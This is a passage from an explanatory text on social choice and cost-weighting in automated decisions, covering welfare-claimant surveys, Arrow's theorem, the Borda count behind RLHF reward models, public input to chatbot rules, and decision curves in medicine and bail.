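Dong and colleagues tested how well benefit claimants and non-claimants can predict each other's preferences. They recruited 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom were claiming benefits, and 1,462 people in the UK, nearly half of whom were claiming Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Participants read about programs that were faster than a public servant but wrongly rejected more claims. They rated each program from 0 (definitely prefer the public servant) to 100 (definitely prefer the program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other group would.

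| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept for a decision one week faster | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' average rating, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (could be chance) |

If the points in the first row are a share of all claims, the Americans on average treated one wrongful rejection as equal to about 42 weeks of waiting, and the British to about 20. The American average mostly reflects the views of non-claimants. The overall average rating in that sample was only about 1 point from the non-claimants' average, but nearly 5 points from the claimants'.

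The British participants earned an extra 3p for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average, up to a total of 60p on top of a £1.60 fee. Non-claimants still overestimated how willing claimants were to let software decide. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew claimants, did no better. Telling people that claimants could appeal to a public servant didn't change their preferences.

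The gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and a third study fits the pattern less well. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy, while claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that the study didn't measure and that non-claimants don't recognise. The results give an agency good reason to ask claimants directly, whichever group is better at guessing.

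### Which preferences to admit

Some answers may deserve less weight than others. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed two filters in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). The first keeps only well-informed, carefully considered preferences, and the second excludes antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice.

The first filter is easiest to defend when someone is wrong about a fact. For example, a claimant may oppose the software because they believe a false rumour that it shares data with the police. The agency can correct the rumour and ask again. This is safer than guessing what a better-informed claimant would say, because an agency that guesses could dismiss anyone who disagrees with it as misinformed.

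The second filter would apply to taxpayers who want more wrongful rejections because they dislike people on benefits. Harsanyi thought that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't be a reason to help them hurt another. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any *external preference*, meaning a preference about what other people should get. Counting even kind ones is a problem, because a popular person's welfare then counts once through their own preferences and again through their friends'.

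Dong and colleagues asked non-claimants to think about someone else's claim, and Dworkin's rule would exclude much of what those non-claimants said. The rule seems too strict if a non-claimant is giving a moral judgement about how the state should treat people, since public decisions need such judgements. An agency could ask people separately what they want for themselves and what they think is fair.

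Preferences that people have adapted to hardship are harder to handle. Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally the more deprived group. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) compares such people to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, which he thought compatible with freedom.

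Claimants' answers could put a low weight on speed because that is their considered view or because they have become resigned to waiting. The agency could speed up decisions in one region for a few months and then ask claimants there again. If they now cared much more about speed, resignation would be a plausible explanation for their original answers. Discarding those answers without such evidence would mean overruling the poorest people most often. It would be better to keep them and also look at facts such as rent arrears and missed meals.

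Some people can't answer, including young children, people with severe dementia and people who haven't been born. Next year's claimants will probably resemble this year's, so a survey of current claimants can represent them. For people in the distant future, a planner can rely on needs that almost anyone would have, such as health and safety, or appoint somebody to speak for them. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as though they were living there in 2060. This makes participants consider future residents, but nobody can check their guesses, and the claimant study suggests that people can misjudge even their own neighbours.

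### Three groups and five thresholds

After choosing whose answers to use, an organisation needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that combines people's differing judgements into one set of costs. Suppose a hospital asks 100 people how many false alarms are as bad as one missed heart attack. The 60 members of the public say 4, the 30 doctors say 9, and the 10 former heart patients say 99. These ratios imply thresholds of 20%, 10% and 1%.

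| Aggregation rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 20% |
| Average the thresholds of all 100 people | 15.1% |
| Average the thresholds of the three groups | 10.3% |
| Average the cost ratios of all 100 people | 6.3% |
| Average the cost ratios of the three groups | 2.6% |

A patient with a 12% risk would set off the alarm under the last three rules but not under the first two. Under the majority vote, only the public's judgements affect the result. Equal weight per group gives each former patient six times the influence of each member of the public, which may be fair if former patients know more about what is at stake. But the result depends on how the hospital divides people into groups. If it counted men and women in the public as two groups, the average threshold across groups would rise from 10.3% to 12.8%, and the patient with a 12% risk would no longer set off the alarm.

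Averaging the ratios and averaging the thresholds give different results because they compare people differently. Averaging the ratios assumes that everyone considers a false alarm equally bad, and sets no limit on how bad each person can consider a miss. Averaging the thresholds gives everyone the same total to divide between the two mistakes, so a former patient assigns 0.99 to a miss and 0.01 to a false alarm, while a member of the public assigns 0.8 and 0.2. We can't tell from the answers which method is right, because a former patient who rates a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm may dread a missed heart attack more than other people do, or may just mind false alarms less.

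Economists call this the problem of *interpersonal comparisons*. Surveys that use the standard gamble avoid it by fixing the values of death and full health at the same levels for everyone. Many people would endorse this decision to treat everyone's life as equally valuable, but it is an assumption rather than a survey result.

Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the ten former patients said 999 instead of 99, the average ratio would rise from 15 to 105, and the threshold would fall from 6.3% to 0.9%. They would gain nothing by exaggerating in a majority vote. Majority voting works well here because thresholds lie on a line. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

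### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is less reliable when the options differ in several ways. Suppose three equal groups rank three principles for allocating lungs.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Sickest patient | Youngest patient | Nearest patient |
| Group 2 | Youngest patient | Nearest patient | Sickest patient |
| Group 3 | Nearest patient | Sickest patient | Youngest patient |

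Two of the three groups prefer the sickest patient to the youngest, two prefer the youngest to the nearest, and two prefer the nearest to the sickest. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever principle the committee picks, two thirds of the people would prefer the same alternative.

Kenneth Arrow, who later sat on the panel that reviewed oil-spill surveys, proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule fully avoids such problems. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all these conditions:

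- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always become the group's.

The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid its conclusion, but then somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

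*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem of Sen's about rights to chatbots trained on people's judgements. In Sen's best-known example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each has the right to decide what he reads, the libertine reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. Sen proved that no rule can always respect such rights for at least two people and also follow unanimous preferences. People could create a similar conflict by voting on what other people's chatbots may discuss. In Sen's example, the conflict disappears if the rule ignores external preferences, here those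 about what the other person reads, as Dworkin recommended.

Training a chatbot differs from holding an election, because each rater compares only a few answers and the chatbot must then produce answers that no rater has seen. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how such differences affect what the voting theorems imply. (RLHF stands for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual name for this kind of training.)

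### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Engineers who fit one reward model to many raters' choices are also implicitly using an aggregation rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting method. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

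The basic reason is simple. The fit is best when, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where $r$ is an answer's score, $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who choose $a$ over $b$, and each sum covers all the other answers. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the average number in the data. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so they must also have more actual wins.

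*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Each first place earns 2 points and each second place 1, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would predict that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%.

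Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's second condition. The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If blue's three supporters pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one participant by chance and follows that person's ranking. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, but a chatbot's behaviour could then depend on one person with unusual views.

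Red is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours such consensus options. For a chatbot's default behaviour, an answer everyone can tolerate may be better than one a bare majority loves.

A more serious problem is that comparisons don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 from reading about the grant, and the poorer 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. If the poorer users gained only 2, the average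 would be −0.4 and the comparisons would be the same, so more raters wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the order of average benefits from such data. The fitted scores give the right order in some cases, for example when people's departures from the average follow the same bell curve for every answer.

They also suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A version that penalised answers with a wide range of scores did this for 13% of the prompts, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

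The Borda result assumes that the fitting process can give each answer any score and that every pair is equally likely to come up. Real reward models are less flexible, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that common types can't always reproduce the Borda ranking. How companies collect data also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority when only one person judges each pair. So the theorem is a good guide to what pooling tends to do, but it doesn't exactly describe any particular chatbot.

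Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit people can lose, assuming each person chooses according to the logit formula. Its parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently people pick the answer they like better. At $\beta = 5$, someone picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. Even then, a method that gets one comparison from each person can't guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average benefit. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, achieves the best possible guarantee. When people choose very consistently, the guarantee for ordinary RLHF is at best about half as good. RLHF's guarantee can be far worse when engineers keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. These guarantees describe worst cases, and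 typical losses may be much smaller.

A chatbot can also give different people different answers, which reduces the need to aggregate. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that gives each of several overlapping groups its own guarantee. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that did worst, the best single mix of coffees was on average 1.08 times as good as what their method served, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. But a hospital can't give the same lungs to two patients, so it still has to settle the disagreement. None of these methods fixes a poor choice of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model based on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't represent society's preferences.

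### Voting on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) chose the Borda count. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff picked the recipient for each donation, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

The researchers helped staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to build personal models of how to choose who receives each donation. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other features. Software then estimated how much weight the person gave each feature. Of the fifteen people who also wrote scoring rules by hand, ten said the software's estimate represented them better and five chose their own rules. For each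 new donation, the 23 personal models rank the possible recipients, the Borda count combines the rankings, and a member of staff chooses from the top twelve.

The participants also discussed how much say each group should have. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient representative had 3. Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 past donations.

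| | Staff's actual choices | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The combined models spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the trips. But the comparison can't show how much of this came from involving more people. Lee and colleagues attribute the old pattern partly to staff picking organisations they had dealt with recently, and a formula the staff wrote alone might have fixed that too. The results also come from a simulation, so they don't show how often organisations would have accepted the food.

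Taking part changed some people's views. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but began to doubt this after seeing the volunteers' models. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access.

Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food had no vote because the charity didn't have their contact details and most of them knew nothing about how the food reached them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. These staff know their clients much better than a typical taxpayer knows a benefit claimant, but the study gives no way to check their judgement.

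### Public input to chatbot rules

AI companies also write rules for how their chatbots should behave, and some have asked the public to help. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and suggest their own. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written "constitution". Polis, the online tool they used, sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions.

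The organisers chose principles by multiplying the levels of support in the groups to get a score. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200. A principle with 90% support in the large group and 20% in the small one has 76% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A principle with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher. The rule protects the smaller group from principles it strongly opposes, but it sometimes overrides a large majority.

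About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, and in its tests the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias and was about as good at language and maths. The effect on the commercial product was smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights.

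OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may be too high as a measure of agreement with the Model Spec itself, because the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data.

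OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company changed its guidance on political content. OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks participants hadn't seen, such as looser rules making mass political manipulation easier. Such risks are a fair reason not to apply a survey mechanically, but weighing them left the company to decide which public views to accept. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

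*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up released in January 2026, produced a public dataset instead of new rules. The dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers, most written by participants in the 2025 exercise. One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Under some criteria, a good answer would present both sides of the argument, and under one it would take a clear stance. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, and here it kept the one for presenting both sides. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

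The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed more often with the crowd's combined ranking, on about 75% of pairs. The researchers made that ranking by averaging each answer's position across participants, a method called a Borda count.

The scores also depend on how to weigh strong feelings against the number of people rating. In the full dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

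## Deciding when the costs remain uncertain

Suppose a hospital's survey gives a cost ratio of 20, while its doctors' past decisions imply 9. The hospital has reasons to doubt both numbers, and more data may not resolve the difference. It still has to choose a program and a threshold, but both ratios may lead to the same choice.

### The ratio at which the choice changes

Two programs screen the same 1,000 patients. Program A catches 80 heart attacks and sets off 200 false alarms, while program B catches 60 and sets off 50. A catches 20 more heart attacks but sets off 150 more false alarms, so it is better if $20r > 150$, where $r$ is the cost ratio. The *break-even ratio* is therefore 7.5. Both sources' estimates, 9 and 20, are above it, so the hospital should choose A and doesn't need to decide which source to believe.

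Break-even analysis can also narrow a disagreement between groups. In the last section's example, the doctors (9) and the former patients (99) would choose A, and the public (4) would choose B. The groups don't have to agree on an exact cost ratio, only on whether a missed heart attack is worse than 7.5 false alarms. But the 7.5 is also an estimate. If A really catches 75 heart attacks, the break-even ratio is 10, and the doctors should switch to B.

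In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of analysis to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, contributes to a recommendation for the judge. The researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the recommendation in each of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

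Nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved if the judge had released them without it, but random assignment still allows a comparison. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, a judge who sees the score requires bail from 10 more people, and 4 fewer of those released miss court. Both groups of cases should contain the same number of people who would miss court if released, so 4 of the 10 extra bail decisions were justified and 6 were not. This gives a break-even ratio of 1.5. In the real data, seeing the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake.

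Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge alone with a system that always follows the score. They state the ratio the other way round, as the cost of a false positive (unnecessary cash bail) relative to a false negative. The figure for any new crime comes from the version they published in 2025.

| Outcome to prevent | Judge is better if unnecessary bail is at least this many times as bad | Same limit as a cost ratio |
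|---|---|---|
| Missing court | 1.63 | 0.61 or lower |
| Any new crime | 1.78 | 0.56 or lower |
| New violent crime | 0.35 | 2.9 or lower |

Outside these limits, the researchers couldn't tell from the data which was better. The score alone wasn't clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The pattern comes from the cases where the judge and the score disagreed. In 21% of the cases the judge decided without seeing the score, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail. In another 9%, the judge required bail although the score recommended release. Outcomes are known only for the first group. Following the score would have imposed unnecessary bail on more people in that group than it could have spared in the second, so anyone who cares mainly about avoiding unnecessary bail should prefer the judge. For someone who cares mainly about crime, the choice depends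 on which system would allow more of it, and the difference was generally too uncertain to tell.

The result is therefore less favourable to the judge than "the score never won" suggests. Many people would say that a violent crime is more than 2.9 times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail, and the study is inconclusive at those values. It also used interim data, and the comparison was inconclusive for white and female defendants when the outcome was a missed court date or any new crime.

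D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that an explicit cost ratio is especially useful when the two mistakes hurt different people. In lending, a default costs the lender money, while a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant and never appears in the lender's repayment records. A lender that tracks only its approval and default rates can easily overlook wrongful refusals.

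### Decision curves

A break-even ratio compares two options. For several options and many possible ratios, medical researchers use *decision curves*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that reflected clinical value better than the usual statistics do, but took less work than a full decision analysis. For each threshold $p_t$, the researcher calculates

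$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients. The last fraction is 1 divided by the cost ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His cost ratio is 4, so each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive.

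The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients for programs A and B, assuming that 100 of the patients are having a heart attack.

| Threshold (cost ratio) | A | B | Alarm for everyone | Alarm for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (49) | 76 | 59 | 82 | 0 |
| 5% (19) | 69 | 57 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% (9) | 58 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% (4) | 30 | 47.5 | −125 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20%, B is worth as much as a test that catches 47.5 heart attacks with no false alarms. A and B are worth the same at a threshold of about 11.8%, which is equivalent to the break-even ratio of 7.5. The table also shows that at 2% the hospital would do better to ignore both programs and test everyone, which comparing only A with B would not reveal.

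A and B give fixed yes-or-no answers here. When a model gives probabilities, the researcher reclassifies the patients at each threshold, so the numbers of true and false positives change along the curve. The right way to read the graph is to fix a threshold and see which option has the highest net benefit. Looking for the highest point on a curve is a mistake, because net benefit tends to be greatest at low thresholds, where each false positive is given little weight.

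Net benefit can help when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper about statistical tests for net benefit, cites a comparison of two models of prostate cancer risk. One was better at ranking men by risk, but its probabilities were less accurate. Net benefit reflects both the ranking and the accuracy of the probabilities, since both affect who gets a biopsy.

In a 2026 study of another prostate cancer model, *Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone*, the net benefit at a 30% threshold was 0.049 for the model and −0.088 for biopsying everyone. Dividing the difference of 0.137 by 0.3/0.7 gives about 0.32, so using the model at that threshold is equivalent to sparing about 32 of every 100 men a biopsy without missing any more cancers. But these figures come from the patients used to build the model. In a separate group of 63 men, the model showed little benefit.

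The 30% threshold illustrates a common criticism because it came from a statistical formula, not from asking men about biopsies. A decision curve shows the result for each cost ratio, but somebody still has to decide which ratios are reasonable. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* used thresholds from 10% to 40%, which are ratios from 9 down to 1.5. The researchers explained that they would be surprised if any man wanted a biopsy at a risk below 10%. That may be right, but the survey methods described earlier could have tested it.

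The basic formula also leaves out the cost of running the test and assumes that every missed case is equally bad. A hospital whose patients disagree about the threshold can still use the curves if one option is best across the whole range of their thresholds. If the curves cross within that range, the hospital has to narrow the range or find another way to choose.

### Combining stated and observed choices

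Estimating a single set of costs from both surveys and behaviour can narrow the range. Transport researchers, including Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa, developed the method around 1990 to predict how people would travel, and health economists later adopted it. Tami Mark and Joffre Swait used it in 2004 to study how doctors choose drugs for alcoholism.

Surveys and observed choices make up for each other's weaknesses. Observed choices have real consequences, so hypothetical bias doesn't affect them. But faster trains usually cost more, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and price, and there are no observed choices for a railway that hasn't been built. A survey can vary time and price independently and describe the unbuilt railway.

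The analyst can't simply put the two sets of choices in one file, because people may choose more erratically in one setting than in the other. In the logit formula, erratic choices make all the coefficients smaller. Joint estimation therefore adds a *scale parameter*, $\mu$, to the formula for observed choices:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(V_A-V_B)}}.$$

The formula for the survey stays the same, with $\mu$ fixed at 1.

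| | Missed heart attack | False alarm | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.60 | 0.020 | 30 |
| Records, case 1 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 30 |
| Records, case 2 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 10 |

In case 1, the records' coefficients are half the survey's, so $\mu$ is 0.5 and the two sources imply the same relative costs. The analyst can then use the survey to estimate the cost of a harm that isn't in the records. If the survey's coefficient for a night on a planned observation ward is 0.10, that night is as bad as five false alarms.

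In case 2, the coefficient for a missed heart attack implies a $\mu$ of 0.5 and the one for a false alarm implies 1.5, so no single scale parameter can reconcile them. Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for such conflicts in 1993. The analyst fits a model to each source separately, then fits one to both together with shared costs and a free scale parameter. If the joint model fits much worse, the sources imply different costs, not just different scales. In 1994, Wiktor Adamowicz, Louviere and Michael Williams compared the two kinds of data on trips to rivers and lakes in Alberta and found similar preferences after adjusting for scale.

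If the test fails, pooling the sources is a bad idea. The pooled ratio would fall between 10 and 30, and where it fell would depend heavily on which source had more data. The analyst can instead let the disputed cost differ between the sources and keep the other costs the same, but then has to choose which source's value for the disputed cost to use.

When stated and inferred costs disagree, the reason matters for choosing between them. David Brownstone and Kenneth Small's *Valuing Time and Reliability* (2005) covers drivers in southern California who could pay to use faster lanes. Their behaviour implied that an hour saved on the morning commute was worth $20 to $40, while their survey answers implied less than half as much. Hypothetical bias usually runs the other way, with people saying they would pay more than they actually do.

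One possible explanation is that drivers overestimate delays. If a driver remembers a 10-minute delay as 20 minutes, the amount he will pay to avoid it on the road will match his survey answer for a 20-minute delay. Observed choices would then better predict how many drivers will pay a toll, while the survey would better measure what a minute is worth to them. A joint estimate would be wrong for both purposes. Agreement between the sources doesn't prove that they're right either, because the same mistaken belief can affect both.

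### Keeping costs out of training

Costs are easier to revise if engineers use them only to set the threshold. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines when this also leads to better decisions.

If a model could learn perfectly, it would make no difference, because weighting the cases has the same effect as moving the threshold. With heart attacks weighted at nine to one, a patient whose true probability is $q$ gets the score

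$$s = \frac{9q}{9q + (1-q)},$$

so a 10% risk becomes a score of 50%.

Real models learn from limited data, and engineers restrict the models' complexity to keep them from memorising it. Training balances the reward for telling patients apart against these restrictions. If the weights reduce that reward, the model learns fewer distinctions and its probabilities bunch closer to the average.

Suppose a miss costs 7 times as much as a false alarm, so the best threshold is 12.5%. Without weights, a model gives half of 1,000 patients a risk of 2% and the other half 18%, and both figures are accurate. The hospital raises the alarm for the second half, which leads to 10 misses and 410 false alarms, at a total cost of 480. Now suppose weighting blurs the two groups, so that their risks are 8% and 12% after correction for the weights. Both risks are below the threshold, so the hospital never raises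 the alarm, and the 100 misses cost 700. Lowering the threshold to 10% wouldn't restore the lost information, because high-risk and low-risk patients are now more mixed within each group.

Gans proves that, under three conditions, training without costs is at least as good as training with them for every possible set of costs, including ones nobody considered during training. The outcome must be yes or no, one of the two models must be a blurred version of the other, and users must be able to apply the right threshold without effort.

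The most important condition is that the weights reduce the reward for learning. For the usual training loss, this is guaranteed only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 1/9 meet the condition, but weights of 9 and 1 don't, although the ratio is the same. Under Gans's formula, weights of 9 and 1 strengthen the reward for learning because they make the whole loss larger relative to the restrictions on complexity. Engineers therefore can't use the theorem to predict what will happen in a particular system unless they also know how its loss is scaled.

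Experiments more directly support leaving costs out of training and adjusting for them afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using neural networks that read chest X-rays, with pneumonia weighted at 99 to 1. They judged all the models by the weighted loss, which averaged 0.805 for models trained with the weights and 0.749 for models trained without them and adjusted later. The worst adjusted run beat the best weighted one. Adjusted models also had a lower average loss for the other X-ray weightings tested and for two sets of everyday images.

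The difference in actual decisions was smaller. On a measure of how useful the final classifications were, adjusting after training improved the pneumonia result from 0.292 to 0.309 but made no difference for two of the other conditions. Earlier studies had found that it mattered little whether costs were included during or after training, as long as they were included. Autor and colleagues agree that costs should be included, because models trained without weights and never adjusted did worse than those trained with weights.

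Gans also describes situations where building in the costs works better. A busy doctor may not have time to interpret a probability, so a cruder tool that is easier to use could lead to better decisions. He cites a 2023 study in which radiologists often overrode accurate probabilities from software in favour of their own worse judgements. But he notes that designers can usually train the model without costs and then show doctors a simple recommendation or a few risk categories. This saves doctors the same effort and keeps the probabilities for later use.

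A stable goal is a stronger reason to train preferences into a model. Training a chatbot on human feedback builds in one set of preferences, which helps if they are measured well and won't change. If different uses call for different trade-offs, say between helpfulness and caution, Gans's analysis supports keeping the original model and using a separate scorer to pick among its answers. His proof assumes that the scorer always finds the best available answer. In practice, the system has to generate and score several answers to every request, which takes more computation, and it may still miss the best one.

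### Choosing for a whole range of costs

Separation lets the hospital postpone its choice of costs, but the hospital still needs a threshold or a program today. Suppose its best evidence narrows the cost ratio to between 4 and 12, a range that includes the break-even ratio of 7.5. If the hospital can say how likely each ratio is, it can choose the program with the lower average cost. Otherwise, it needs a rule that works without probabilities.

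Under the most cautious rule, the hospital picks the program whose highest possible cost is lowest. Measured in false alarms, both programs cost the most when the ratio is 12, so the hospital makes the same choice as if it assumed the ratio was 12. Leonard Savage suggested a less one-sided rule in 1951, now known as *minimax regret*. The *regret* of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice would have, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table gives each program's regret in false alarms.

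| | Ratio is 4 | Ratio is 12 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Program B | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The rule picks A. Using A for a random 56% of patients and B for the rest would lower the worst-case regret to about 39, but the hospital would have to explain why two patients with the same ECG got different treatment.

One drawback of minimax regret is that unlikely ratios count as much as likely ones. Another is that only the ends of the range matter, so whoever sets them largely decides the result. If the bottom of the range were 2 instead of 4, A's worst-case regret would rise to 110 and the rule would pick B.

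The choice of program also depends on the unit. If regret is measured in missed heart attacks instead of false alarms, A's worst-case regret is 70/4 = 17.5 and B's is 90/12 = 7.5, so the rule now favours B, although the patients and programs are the same. The same problem arose when combining people's judgements, where averaging ratios and averaging thresholds gave different results. To choose a unit, the hospital would need a reason to think that one of the two harms is a more stable measure than the other.

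An extra option can also change the choice between the first two. Suppose a program C catches 55 heart attacks with 5 false alarms. The worst-case regrets, measured in false alarms, are now 95 for A, 90 for B and 105 for C, so the rule switches from A to B. B is chosen because it is never very far behind the best program, even though it is no longer the best at any ratio (C is best below 7.8 and A is best above it). A hospital that fears a large mistake may accept that, but one that makes thousands of similar choices would probably do better using its best guess at the ratio.

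Ben-Michael and colleagues also used a cautious rule, to decide when the judge should follow the bail score, but their uncertainty was about how people given bail would have behaved, not about costs. Their rule follows the score only where doing so would reduce errors even under the worst assumption about those people. This limited the score to a small number of cases with high risk scores and a warning of violence, and lowered the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The rule protects against replacing a good judge with a bad score, but it treats the judge as the default. A rule that made the score the default, and let the judge overrule it only with equally strong proof, could leave many of the same cases to the score. The researchers mention minimax regret as an alternative but didn't try it.

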